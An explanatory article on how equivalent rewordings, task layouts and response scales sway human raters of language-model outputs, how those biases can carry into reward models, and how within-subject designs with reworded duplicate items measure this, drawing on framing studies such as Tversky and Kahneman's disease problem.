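# Measuring how wording sways human raters: within-subject designs and reworded duplicate items

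## What does it mean for a rater to be sensitive to framing?

A rater is anyone paid or asked to judge what a language model writes. A rater is sensitive to framing when a change in wording that doesn't change the meaning shifts the rater's answer in a predictable direction. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and since the early 1980s they have documented it in choices about medicine, money and public policy. Developers train models on ratings of model outputs, so the raters' habit of responding to a particular phrase can pass into the model.

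### From a rating to a model's behavior

The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Lambert (2025) divides it into three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which outputs people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model.

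Raters usually work through a queue of items. In the most common kind, they read a prompt with two answers and choose between them. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is, for instance on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Other tasks show a single answer and ask for a score from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Much of this detail never reaches the reward model. Lambert notes that developers who collected eight-point comparisons still reduced them to a binary signal before training.

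Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, give a compact account of what happens next. The reward model takes in a prompt with an answer and puts out a single number, r. Most developers tie these numbers to the raters' choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons in which only the gap between the two numbers counts:

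P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If 70% of raters pick A over B, and this pair is considered in isolation, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. If another wording of the question had brought A's share down to 55% for the same two answers, the best-fitting gap would be about 0.20, and a language model trained against those scores would gain less than a quarter as much extra reward for writing A instead of B.

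The reward model can't correct for this wording effect because the usual training record leaves out the question the rater was asked about the answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, gives the standard entry in a preference dataset as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preferences, but this can carry over the same wording effect because the training uses the same choices.

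It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. Lambert reports that biases in preference data pass easily to the final model, and that researchers have not studied well how subtle interface changes affect users.

### The disease problem and description invariance

The standard demonstration of a framing effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people. Two programs were available, one with a certain result and one that was a gamble. One group read about the programs in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

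| Wording | Certain program | Gamble | Share choosing the certain program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, so the two certain programs have the same result, and so do the two gambles. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) shows that the gamble also saves 200 people on average (1/3 × 600), so the expected number of survivors is the same in all four descriptions. Someone may reasonably prefer either certainty or the chance of saving everyone. But a person who chooses the certain program under the first wording should also choose it under the second, and the majority choice reversed between the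 two wordings.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In this theory, each additional life saved adds less value than the one before, so saving 200 people for certain is worth more than a one-third chance of saving 600 (v(200) > ⅓v(600)). Each additional death likewise adds less pain, so 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600. The wording sets the reference point, which determines whether people evaluate the options as lives saved or as deaths.

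The effect has held up well. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave the problem to 234 Princeton undergraduates, of whom 28% chose the gamble in the first wording and 68% in the second. They define a framing effect as a change in the share of people who choose an option, even if the majority choice stays the same. In an earlier experiment by another researcher, the gamble's share went from 54% to 81%. That researcher did not count the result as a framing effect because most people chose the gamble in both wordings, but LeBoeuf and Shafir do. Their definition is more useful for ratings because a reward model trained on a 54% preference differs from one trained on an 81% preference.

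The students' choices violate description invariance, the principle that "the preference between options should be independent of their description", as Tversky and Kahneman put it in their 1986 paper *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. They suggested treating two descriptions as the same problem if the person choosing would, on reflection, regard them as the same. The two choices should then agree even if the person never stops to reflect. LeBoeuf and Shafir state the requirement more broadly, so that it covers equivalent ways of asking for a preference as well as equivalent descriptions of the options. Rating tasks need the broader version because their wording varies both in the question and in the descriptions of the options.

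Expertise may not protect raters from framing effects. In their 1986 paper, Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery and the period after it, while others read that 10 of 100 die. Radiation, which killed nobody during treatment, was chosen by 18% of those who read the survival figure and 44% of those who read the death figure. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients. Tversky and Kahneman contrast such choices with vision. A white circle seen from a sharp angle in dim light still looks white and circular because vision converts what reaches the eye into a standard form, but people do not automatically do the same with the options in a decision.

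### Equivalent wordings and changes of emphasis

Many changes of wording alter what the rater is supposed to consider. Kühberger separates the two cases with a distinction from the political scientist James Druckman. Equivalent wordings present the same facts in different terms, such as ground beef that is 80% lean or 20% fat. Emphasis wordings select different considerations. A speaker can present government aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a matter of public spending, and a listener who warms to the first and cools at the second has not contradicted herself, because each description brings up a reason that the other leaves out. Description invariance applies only to equivalent wordings, and so only they can reveal an inconsistency. (Some researchers dispute whether even the standard examples are fully equivalent.)

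Much of what looks like framing in rating work is a change of emphasis, where the new wording asks about a different quality. "Would this answer help a beginner?" and "Is this answer precise enough for an engineer?" may well deserve different replies. An experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) is probably another example. Participants compared pairs of short routes taken by a simulated vehicle, which lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and earned fifty at the goal. In one arm, the researchers changed only the question shown with the routes, to make people judge by a particular quantity, such as the points collected along the route or how far the driving fell short of the best available. Stated preferences shifted significantly in some settings but not in others. This is good evidence that the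 question matters but weak evidence that anyone was inconsistent, since a route can be ahead on points and still contain the worse driving.

Truly equivalent wordings are easiest to write when the material contains numbers. *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, a reference entry on the distinction, notes that most political issues involve some quantity that can be expressed in more than one way. Chatbot answers often contain no quantity like this, so the designer of a consistency check has to find equivalent wordings for the question put to the rater, the prompt, or the scale instead.

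### Where wording enters a rating task

Suppose a rater compares two answers about getting red wine out of a carpet. Answer A offers five methods, one of which would bleach the carpet. Answer B offers one dull method that works. When asked which answer is better, the rater picks A because it is thorough. Later in the queue, the rater sees the same pair with the question "Which answer is worse?", looks for faults, notices that one method would bleach the carpet, and picks A again. If the task allows no ties, the two choices contradict each other.

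Christian and colleagues cite research in which people considered two vacation destinations, one with many attractions and many drawbacks and one with few of either. People tended to pick the first both when asked which trip they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. Raters of model outputs are normally asked which response is better, not which is worse. Christian and colleagues suspect that this practice leaves reward models unable to distinguish finely enough among bad answers, including harmful ones. They tested ten public reward models by scoring every item in each model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question. When the question was about the best thing ever, scores in nine of the ten distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. When it was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed on average, though clearly in only five models.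 This resembles the human tendency, but the test doesn't show that the pattern came from the raters, because nobody varied what the raters read, and "best" and "worst" in these prompts call for different answers anyway.

The wording of the item itself can also sway a rater. Suppose a user writes, "My surgeon says this operation succeeds in 90 of 100 patients. Should I have it?" The model replies that the operation sounds like a reasonable option and suggests asking about recovery time. A rater gives this reply 4 out of 5. Later the rater sees the same reply under a paraphrased prompt that gives the same odds but says the operation "fails in 10 of 100 patients", and gives it a 2 because it now seems careless.

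Framing is hardest to notice in the response scale. Suppose one version of a task has five labels, from "very poor" to "excellent", numbered 1 to 5, and another numbers the same labels from −2 to +2. A rater who calls an answer "poor" on the first scale might hesitate to give it a negative number and choose "okay" on the second. These responses conflict, because renumbering doesn't change what the labels mean. Switching from a five-point comparison to an eight-point one, however, removes the option of a tie, so a rater who reports a tie on the first and leans slightly toward A on the second hasn't been inconsistent.

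### Two designs and two kinds of duplicate

To test whether wording matters, a researcher can show each version to a different group of raters and compare the groups' answers. Tversky and Kahneman used this between-subjects design with groups of 152 and 155 students. In a within-subject design, each rater sees both wordings, and the researcher compares that rater's two answers. LeBoeuf and Shafir ran one study of each kind. The two designs can give different results because a rater who sees the second wording may remember the first.

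An annotation queue suits a within-subject design because the same person rates many items and an old one can return unannounced. A reframed duplicate is an item that returns in different but logically equivalent words, like the prompt about the surgeon. Researchers also include exact repeats, because raters contradict themselves even when the wording hasn't changed. They get tired, click the wrong button, or face two answers so close in quality that they could choose either. Without measuring this ordinary inconsistency, a researcher would blame the wording for all of it.

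Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat conflicting answers to a repeated item as a sign that the rater may have no real opinion about it. They think conflicting answers to equivalent items with different wording suggest that the rater formed a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They acknowledge that the boundary between these cases is blurry. The second is more worrying for training, though, because random errors tend to cancel out over many ratings, while errors that follow the wording accumulate in one direction. The inconsistency they found in two human feedback datasets did lean in a direction.

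### Consistency is not correctness

If a rater gives conflicting answers to two equivalent items, at least one must be wrong. Reworded duplicates can therefore reveal errors in tasks that have no answer key, which is a large part of their appeal. They do not show which answer was wrong, and if the rater never had a settled view, perhaps neither should count as the true one.

Agreement between the two answers shows much less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A rater with that habit will choose the confident wrong answer under every wording and so pass every duplicate check. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may answer consistently, but a developer who averages their ratings is still mixing measurements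 of two different things, and duplicates won't reveal it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods for this, including statistical comparisons of how different groups respond to the same items and interviews about how raters understand the criteria.

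## What does a comparison between groups of raters show, and what does it hide?

In a between-subjects test, the researcher randomly assigns each rater to one of two wordings and subtracts one group's average from the other's. In a choice task, the estimate is p2 − p1, where p1 and p2 are the shares of the two groups that pick a given option. In a scoring task, it is the difference in mean rating. Random assignment puts roughly equal numbers of strict raters and tired raters in both groups, so the estimate reflects the effect of the wording plus chance differences between the groups.

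The standard error of a difference in shares, which measures how much the difference varies by chance, is √(p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2), where p1 and p2 are the shares and n1 and n2 are the group sizes. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, the shares of 72% and 22% differ by 50 points with a standard error of about 5, so the 95% interval runs from about 40 to 60 points.

The formula assumes that every answer is independent, which fails when each rater judges many items. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) reports an experiment in which 60 raters followed a procedure meant to draw on their lived experience and 44 followed an ordinary one. Each rater judged ten items, and the mean harm rating was 3.12 in the first group and 2.78 in the second. If all 1,040 ratings count as separate evidence, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is less than 1 in 10,000. If each rater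 counts once, it is about 3 in 100. The second calculation is safer because ratings from the same person tend to be similarly harsh or lenient.

A design can be between-subjects for each claim even when every rater sees a mixture of wordings. For *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), researchers prepared 240 items by wording each of 40 factual claims in several ways. They split the items into batches of 20 so that nobody saw two versions of the same claim, and ten people judged each batch.

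### Seven problems, one wording each

LeBoeuf and Shafir's disease experiment was one of seven in a study of 365 students. Each student saw only one wording of any problem, and every problem produced a gap in the predicted direction.

| Problem | Measure | One wording | Other wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Chose the gamble | Lives saved: 28% | Deaths: 68% |
| Sure $400, or an even chance of $300 or $500 | Chose the gamble | Gains: 28% | Losses: 57% |
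| Theater trip | Would buy a $20 ticket | After losing a ticket: 63% | After losing a $20 bill: 83% |
| Election | Voted for Carl | Frank is the status quo: 39% | Carl is the status quo: 57% |
| Cancer treatment | Chose radiation | Survival rates: 27% | Death rates: 51% |
| Cut in real wages | Mean fairness, 4-point scale | Looks like a cut: 2.35 | Looks like a raise: 2.79 |
| Child allowance | Should the poor get more than the rich? (−1 to 1) | Surcharge: −0.90 | Benefit: 0.45 |

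LeBoeuf and Shafir concede that some of these aren't pure framing problems. A lost ticket and a lost banknote are different losses, and the election problem changes which candidate stands for the status quo. They think such differences matter fairly little to what a person should choose.

They also gave each student a personal framing score, the share of the student's answers that matched the prediction for the wording they had read. The mean was 0.63. Students who ignored the wording should average 0.50, because the answer they would give anyway has an even chance of matching the prediction for the version they read. With half the students on each wording, the expected score on a choice problem is ½p2 + ½(1 − p1), or ½ + ½(p2 − p1). The gap, p2 − p1, averages 26 points across the five choice problems in the table, and adding half of that to 0.50 gives 0.63.

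The score is mostly the group gap in another form, so it doesn't mean that wording swayed 63% of the students. It is also a noisy measure of any one person, since a student unaffected by wording would still match at least five of seven predictions almost a quarter of the time.

LeBoeuf and Shafir mainly wanted to know whether thinking harder makes people less susceptible to framing. They asked half the students to give a brief reason for each choice, and they measured everyone's need for cognition, a questionnaire score for how much a person enjoys effortful thought. Neither giving reasons nor having a high need for cognition reduced the framing effect. Of the 28 interactions they tested among wording, reasons and need for cognition, one was significant, about what chance would produce. It was in the cancer problem, and contrary to the idea that giving reasons helps, wording had a clear effect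 on students who gave reasons and no reliable effect on the rest.

A project therefore shouldn't rely on asking raters for a short written reason to remove framing effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir discuss an experiment in which justification helped, but its participants had to think about a problem for 50 minutes before choosing, and an 18-point gap still remained in the disease problem.

### From a task's layout to a trained model

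In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) compared groups of raters and trained models on the resulting labels. In late 2022 they recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a labeling task on hate speech and offensive language. The versions differed only in how the screens were arranged, and all used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions. Each tweet received three labels per version.

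| Version | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

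The single screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common arrangement in practice, produced the fewest labels of both kinds. The effect of question order was less stable across studies. In an earlier experiment they describe, raters labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In their own two-screen versions, the difference was only 1.4 percentage points.

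They then trained BERT, a language model widely used at the time for classifying text, separately on the labels from each version. Models trained on single-screen labels were the worst at detecting offensive language. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive tweets, was 0.772, against 0.792 to 0.802 for the other four versions. Their predictions also agreed less with those of the other models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, that agreement was 0.68 to 0.75, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 among the other four.

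This is good evidence that the design of a rating task can affect a model, though the changes in accuracy were small. Models did no better on test labels from their own version of the task than on labels from other versions, so they hadn't simply learned the rating habits that one layout produced. The experiment doesn't provide direct evidence about wording, but a study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues comes closer. When they reworded their preference question to favor a particular account of preferences, a learning algorithm more often recovered near-optimal behavior from the answers, though the wordings weren't equivalent.

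In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) calculated how much the overall shares of offensive language and hate speech in the 2023 labels varied from version to version. The standard deviation was 3.3 percentage points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. Random sampling of 3,000 tweets alone would produce a standard deviation of less than one point. With the differences between versions included, the variance was 13 to 15 times the sampling variance. A larger set of tweets would reduce only the sampling part.

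Reiter and colleagues also gave the tweets to seven large language models under 12 task designs. In the designs closest to the human ones, the share of tweets labeled offensive varied 1.4 times as much among the models as among people, and the share labeled hate speech varied 1.9 times as much. Asking for both labels together lowered the share labeled offensive by about 6 points among people but raised it by about 2.7 points among the models. A team that replaces some of its raters with a language model would therefore have to test the model separately. Reiter and colleagues held the wording constant and trained no new models on the labels, so their results don't extend the 2023 finding about BERT.

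*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats a label as a measurement that depends on the item, the rater and the context. It also offers a way to check whether a task behaves as if there were one shared right answer or several valid individual ones. If there are several, a difference between layouts doesn't necessarily mean that one of them is less accurate.

### How large is the average effect?

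A much larger body of evidence on equivalent wordings comes from studies of moral judgment. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The experiments described the same options by either their good or their bad outcomes, such as lives saved or lives lost. McDonald and colleagues converted each result to Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of the answers.

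Across the between-subjects experiments, d was 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.57. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size puts 69% of one group above the other group's average. The effect didn't differ reliably between students and non-students, or between online and in-person studies. The second result is useful because so much rating work happens online.

The published figure is probably too high. Small studies with small effects were scarce, and many results clustered at the usual threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that weaker results went unpublished. McDonald and colleagues applied a correction called trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical studies with small effects until they balance those with large effects. It added 93 studies and reduced d to 0.22 (0.16 to 0.28). This figure is also rough, because the correction assumes that missing studies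 caused the imbalance, and small experiments can find larger effects for other reasons, such as a stronger manipulation.

A researcher needs about 65 raters per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.50, and about 325 per wording for an effect of 0.22.

It's also unclear how well either figure applies to ratings of model outputs. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 207 came from the disease problem or a modified version of it. The other 36 give little basis for predicting how raters would react to, say, two descriptions of the same medical advice.

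### The same gap from very different raters

McDonald and colleagues also warn that the difference between the groups' shares doesn't show how many people would change their answers if the wording changed. An earlier meta-analysis made this mistake when it concluded from such differences that about 80% of people's moral intuitions stay the same.

To see why, suppose each rater has two answers, one for each wording, and the researcher observes only one of them. In the first answers from LeBoeuf and Shafir's second study, 25% of the students who read about lives saved chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who read about deaths. Either of the following populations of 100 people would produce those shares.

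| What the person would choose | Fewest flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble under both wordings | 25 | 0 |
| Certain program under both wordings | 43 | 18 |
| Certain program for lives saved, gamble for deaths | 32 | 57 |
| Gamble for lives saved, certain program for deaths | 0 | 25 |
| **People who flip** | **32** | **82** |

In general, the share of people who flip lies between |p1 − p2| and the smaller of p1 + p2 and 2 − p1 − p2. The lower limit holds because the gap equals the flips in the predicted direction minus the flips in the other direction, so it can't exceed their total. The upper limit holds because p1 + p2 equals the share who flip plus twice the share who choose the gamble under both wordings, so the share who flip can't exceed p1 + p2. The same reasoning applied to the certain program gives the limit 2 − p1 − p2.

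More participants would make the two shares more precise but would not close the range. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) makes this point about treatments that may help some people and harm others. Random assignment doesn't show how the two possible outcomes are paired within one person. The paper also notes that the ends of the range require extreme conditions. In the right-hand column above, nobody prefers the gamble under both wordings, and a quarter of the population reacts in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The group shares don't rule this out, although it is hard to believe.

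Information about the raters can sometimes narrow the range. Suppose half of them are cautious people, none of whom gamble under the first wording and 20% of whom gamble under the second. In the other half, 50% gamble under the first wording and 94% under the second. The overall shares are still 25% and 57%. But the share who would flip is now exactly 20% in the first half and between 44% and 56% in the second, which makes it between 32% and 38% of all raters. Real characteristics such as age or expertise would rarely predict answers this well.

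Scores on a scale leave even more room for hidden changes. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) gives the limits for outcomes with any number of values. The largest possible share of raters whose score stays the same is the sum of the smaller of the two groups' shares at each score. If both groups use each of five scores 20% of the time, that maximum is 100% and the minimum is zero, so the two groups can have identical results even if the wording changes every rater's score. *Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) constructs a case in which half the population falls below a threshold under either treatment, but further information about who received which treatment shows that many people cross it in each direction.

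The gap between groups estimates the net shift, which is the share of people who flip in the predicted direction minus the share who flip the other way. This net shift tilts a reward model trained on everyone's choices together, but knowing it isn't enough to decide which raters or individual labels to trust. Averaging over many items can also hide a problem, since a wording that raises scores on medical answers and lowers them on legal ones may show no overall gap.

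### Nine, 221 and the missing context

A different objection concerns what the gap between groups means. In 1999 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked one group to rate how large the number 9 is, from 1 to 10, and another group to rate 221. The average rating for 9 was higher. As Lambdin and Shaffer explain in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?* (2009), Birnbaum thought that 9 brings to mind other single-digit numbers, among which it is large, while 221 brings to mind other three-digit numbers, among which it is small. Each group supplied its own context, so changing the number also changed the context in which it was judged.

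The example turned out to be weaker than the argument it illustrates. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, reproduced the result with the original instructions, with average ratings of 6.10 for 9 and 4.51 for 221. The order reversed when participants used a slider without numbers (2.61 and 3.79) and when they used a scale from 1 to 1,000. On the original scale, more than half the people who rated 9 answered "9", apparently because they thought the response scale was the range of numbers to compare it with.

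But Leong and colleagues then found cases that the scale couldn't explain. On the slider, people rated 9 as larger than 009 (2.43 against 1.94) and −2 as larger than 2 (2.37 against 1.58). The first pair is close to a framing experiment, since 9 and 009 are the same number, as the participants almost certainly knew. The leading zeros probably made them think of larger numbers, so they judged the same quantity against a different standard.

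When each group sees only one version, comparing the groups can hide people's sensitivity to a difference as well as create false inconsistency. Lambdin and Shaffer give the example of base rates, meaning how common something is in the population. When researchers give different base rates to different groups, people's probability judgments barely change, which suggests that they ignore them, but when the same people see several base rates, their judgments change a great deal.

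Defenders of group comparisons reply that ordinary life resembles a between-subjects design. A patient usually hears one description of an operation, and a rater usually sees one version of a question. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, pointed out that when each person receives only one treatment, that treatment is itself a context. For rating work, that context is often the right one. If one wording makes raters apply a stricter standard and score an answer lower, the lower score goes into the training data whether or not their opinion of the answer has changed. Birnbaum's objection is stronger when a researcher wants to conclude that the raters contradict themselves.

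It also applies more to single scores than to choices between two answers, where raters can compare the answers with each other. Scores also depend on the neighboring items. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one rater, after several highly subjective texts in a row, felt inclined to give the next text a lower subjectivity score. Researchers can address this by giving both groups the same surrounding items in random order. The different wordings will still bring different standards to mind, as with the zeros in 009, and the scores alone can't separate this effect from a real difference of opinion between the groups.

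## Do raters who see both versions correct themselves?

A rater who sees both wordings of an item can notice that they mean the same thing and make her answers agree, which she can't do in a between-group comparison, where she sees only one. In their second study, LeBoeuf and Shafir paid 292 Princeton undergraduates to complete a one-hour questionnaire that contained both wordings of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart, and both wordings of the election problem, about 25 minutes apart, with unrelated judgment tasks in between. They changed Programs A and B to Omega and Gamma, and Frank and Carl to Bill and Steve, so that nobody would recognize a problem from the names alone. They also randomized the order of the two wordings.

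Most students chose the same option both times, 72% in the disease problem and 62% in the election problem. Of those who switched, 75% went in the predicted direction in the disease problem and 57% did in the election problem.

Of the students, 43% were consistent on both problems, 48% on only one and 9% on neither. If consistency on one problem were unrelated to consistency on the other, the shares would be similar, at about 45%, 45% and 11%. A single pair is therefore a poor guide to how consistent someone is in general.

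### Why the net shift is smaller than the first-answer gap

Because the order was random, the students' first answers form an ordinary between-subjects experiment. In it, 25% of the students who began with lives saved chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who began with deaths. This 32-point gap makes it hard to believe that the 72% is the share of students who resisted the wording or corrected for it.

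The paired answers give a much smaller figure. Of all students, 28% switched programs between versions. 21% chose the certain program when the wording described lives saved and the gamble when it described deaths, while the other 7% did the opposite. The net shift is 14 points.

If the students had reacted to their second wording as they did to their first, the net shift would also have been about 32 points. Half of them saw each order, so the net shift is the average of the gap in first answers and the gap in second answers:

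net shift = ½ × (first-answer gap + second-answer gap)

14 = ½ × (32 + x), so x = −4

At the start of the hour, the wording moved students' choices by 32 points. When they answered again at the end of the hour, it had no clear effect. Students reading about deaths this time chose the gamble about 4 points less often than students reading about lives saved.

Sampling error doesn't easily explain the difference. The standard error is about 5.5 points for the first-answer gap and about 3 for the net shift. The two figures come from the same students, so the right test is on the difference between them, which is 18 points with a standard error of at most about 5. The −4 is less certain, and the true second-answer gap could be as much as 12 points higher or lower.

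The election problem shows the same pattern less clearly. The first-answer gap was 16 points (63% versus 47%). About 22% of students flipped in the predicted direction and 16% in the opposite direction, which gives a net shift of about 5 points and implies a second-answer gap of about −5.

Carry-over, the influence of a rater's first answer on the second, is a more likely explanation than a change in the students over the hour. If they had all become more willing to gamble, the share choosing the gamble would have risen under both wordings, and the gap between them would have remained. If they had grown tired and started choosing at random, only half of the pairs would have matched. The 28% flip rate also fits carry-over, because it is slightly below the 32% minimum that the bounds in the previous section would require if every student had answered both wordings afresh.

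### Repeating an answer and correcting it

Carry-over can involve more than repeating the first answer. A student might recognize the problem, see that the wording shouldn't matter and think again. The table shows how the disease problem's results would look if everyone handled the second wording the same way, given the 32-point gap in first answers.

| What everyone does at the second wording | Second-answer gap | Net shift |
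|---|---|---|
| Answers as if the problem were new | 32 | 32 |
| Gives an answer that the wording doesn't affect | 0 | 16 |
| Repeats the first answer | −32 | 0 |
| **Students in the study** | **−4** | **14** |

If students repeated their first answers, the gap would be negative, because those who read about deaths second would give the same answers they gave about lives saved, and vice versa.

The students came closest to the middle case, in which the wording no longer influences anyone by the second answer. But a mixture of students could produce the same totals. If 56% repeated their first answer and the other 44% answered afresh, the second-answer gap would also be about −4.

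LeBoeuf and Shafir again measured need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thought. Students who scored above the median were more often consistent than those below it, by 79% to 65% in the disease problem and 68% to 56% in the election problem. Across both problems, 52% of the high scorers were fully consistent, compared with 33% of the low scorers. But the wording had influenced both groups' first answers about equally.

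If the high scorers had used the second version to correct a swayed answer, many of them would have had to change their choice, which would have counted as a flip, but they flipped less often than the low scorers. LeBoeuf and Shafir found no reliable difference between the groups in the first-answer gap or the direction of flips. If both groups had the same 32-point gap in first answers and the same three-to-one split in flips, the second-answer gap in the disease problem would be about 3 points for the low scorers and −11 for the high scorers, which puts the more thoughtful students closer to simply repeating their first answers. These figures are very rough, because each group had only about 70 students for each order. The high scorers may also have made fewer careless choices, which would reduce their flips however they dealt with the wording.

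LeBoeuf and Shafir conclude that these students were good at avoiding inconsistency but not at avoiding framing, and they call the students' consistency "an artifact of sorts". A consistency check can even penalize people for correcting themselves. Someone who chooses the gamble after reading about deaths, realizes 50 minutes later that the options are the same, and settles on the certain program fails the check, while someone who repeats the answer that the wording swayed passes.

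The same thing could happen with the prompt about the surgeon. One rater reads that the operation succeeds in 90 of 100 patients and gives the model's reply a 4. An hour later she reads that it fails in 10 of 100, remembers the reply and gives it another 4. A second rater sees the two prompts in the opposite order and gives the reply a 2 both times. Each rater's scores are consistent, but the order of the prompts alone has produced a two-point difference in the training data.

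A rater who answers both versions the same way repeats their first answer, including any effect the first wording had on it. LeBoeuf and Shafir report flips only for the two orders combined. If flips were equally common in both orders, 36% of the students who read the deaths version first chose the gamble both times, compared with 18% of those who read the lives-saved version first. All of these students passed the consistency check, but the wording they saw first appears to have doubled the share who chose the gamble both times.

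### Do participants see through the design?

Researchers often worry that participants in a within-subject design will notice the connection between the two versions and give matching answers because of it. *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* (Wyszynski and Diederich, 2022) describes the usual precautions, which are to insert a break or filler questions between the versions, or to mix the versions in with other problems.

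Lambdin and Shaffer doubted that the worry justified giving up within-subject designs. They gave 89 students at Wichita State University both versions of three well-known problems in random order. Half saw the two versions on the same page, and half on separate pages.

One was the disease problem. In another, students chose between two lotteries in which they would draw a colored marble from a box. One lottery was at least as good as the other for every color and better for some. In the easy version, students could see this by comparing the colors one by one. The hard version offered the same lotteries but merged colors with the same prize, so the worse lottery seemed to have two ways to win and the better lottery only one.

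The table gives the share of students who chose the certain program or the better lottery. The shares for second answers are based on the total counts minus the first-answer counts.

| Problem | First answers | Second answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease: lives saved / deaths | 76% / 27% | 48% / 40% | 62% / 34% |
| Lotteries: easy / hard version | 96% / 39% | 95% / 27% | 96% / 33% |

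Lambdin and Shaffer conclude that the two designs may be more interchangeable than many researchers think, because the first answers and the full data led to the same conclusion for every problem. In the disease problem, for example, both analyses showed that most students chose the certain program when the outcomes were described as lives saved and the gamble when they were described as deaths. Their conclusion holds for the direction of the effect, but the effect was 49 points in the first answers and 28 in the full data. In the second answers alone, it was only 8 points. With so few students, that 8-point difference could be off by about 20 points either way, but it agrees with LeBoeuf and Shafir's result.

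The lottery effect didn't shrink at all. Students who had picked the better lottery in the easy version still usually picked the worse one in the hard version, probably because they didn't recognize it as the same choice.

The remaining problem asked which of two parents should be awarded custody of a child, or which should be denied it. One parent was average in every respect, and the other had strong advantages and serious drawbacks. Like the vacation example, the problem tests whether people both choose and reject the more extreme option. About three-quarters of the students awarded custody to the average parent, and about three-quarters denied it to the other. The first answers alone gave almost the same result as the full data, so there was no framing effect for carry-over to reduce. This result is also a reason not to assume that "Which answer is better?" and "Which answer is worse?"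 will always produce conflicting ratings.

In a separate experiment, Lambdin and Shaffer gave 72 other students both versions of the problems and asked them to guess the researcher's aim. The marking was lenient. For the disease problem, students only had to say that rewording the question might change the choice. Even so, only 32% guessed correctly for that problem, 7% for the custody problem and 3% for the lotteries. Experts predicted this poorly. Of 46 members of a professional society for research on judgment, 54% had rated the custody problem completely transparent.

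These guesses are good evidence that participants rarely work out the purpose of a study, but carry-over doesn't require them to. A rater who remembers giving an item a 4 can repeat her answer without guessing what the study is for. And 32% is still a large minority. The effect shrank in the disease problem, where students guessed the purpose most often, but not in the lotteries, where almost nobody did. That may matter, but two problems are too few to establish a rule, and the students who guessed weren't the ones whose choices were compared.

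### Does hiding or delaying the second version help?

Lambdin and Shaffer treat within-subject and between-subjects designs as the ends of a continuum. At the within-subject end, a person sees both versions at once. Putting the versions on different pages, then on different days or months, moves the design closer to a between-subjects comparison. They found no significant difference between showing the versions on one page and on two, but a difference had to be at least 20 percentage points for their sample to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

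Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018), in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, tested the usual precautions in three experiments. They used choices between a certain result and a gamble, as in the disease problem, and attribute framing, which describes a single feature positively or negatively, as in the ground beef example. They could measure both effects without any filler or delay, and they found no convincing evidence that hiding the connection between the two versions brought a worthwhile benefit.

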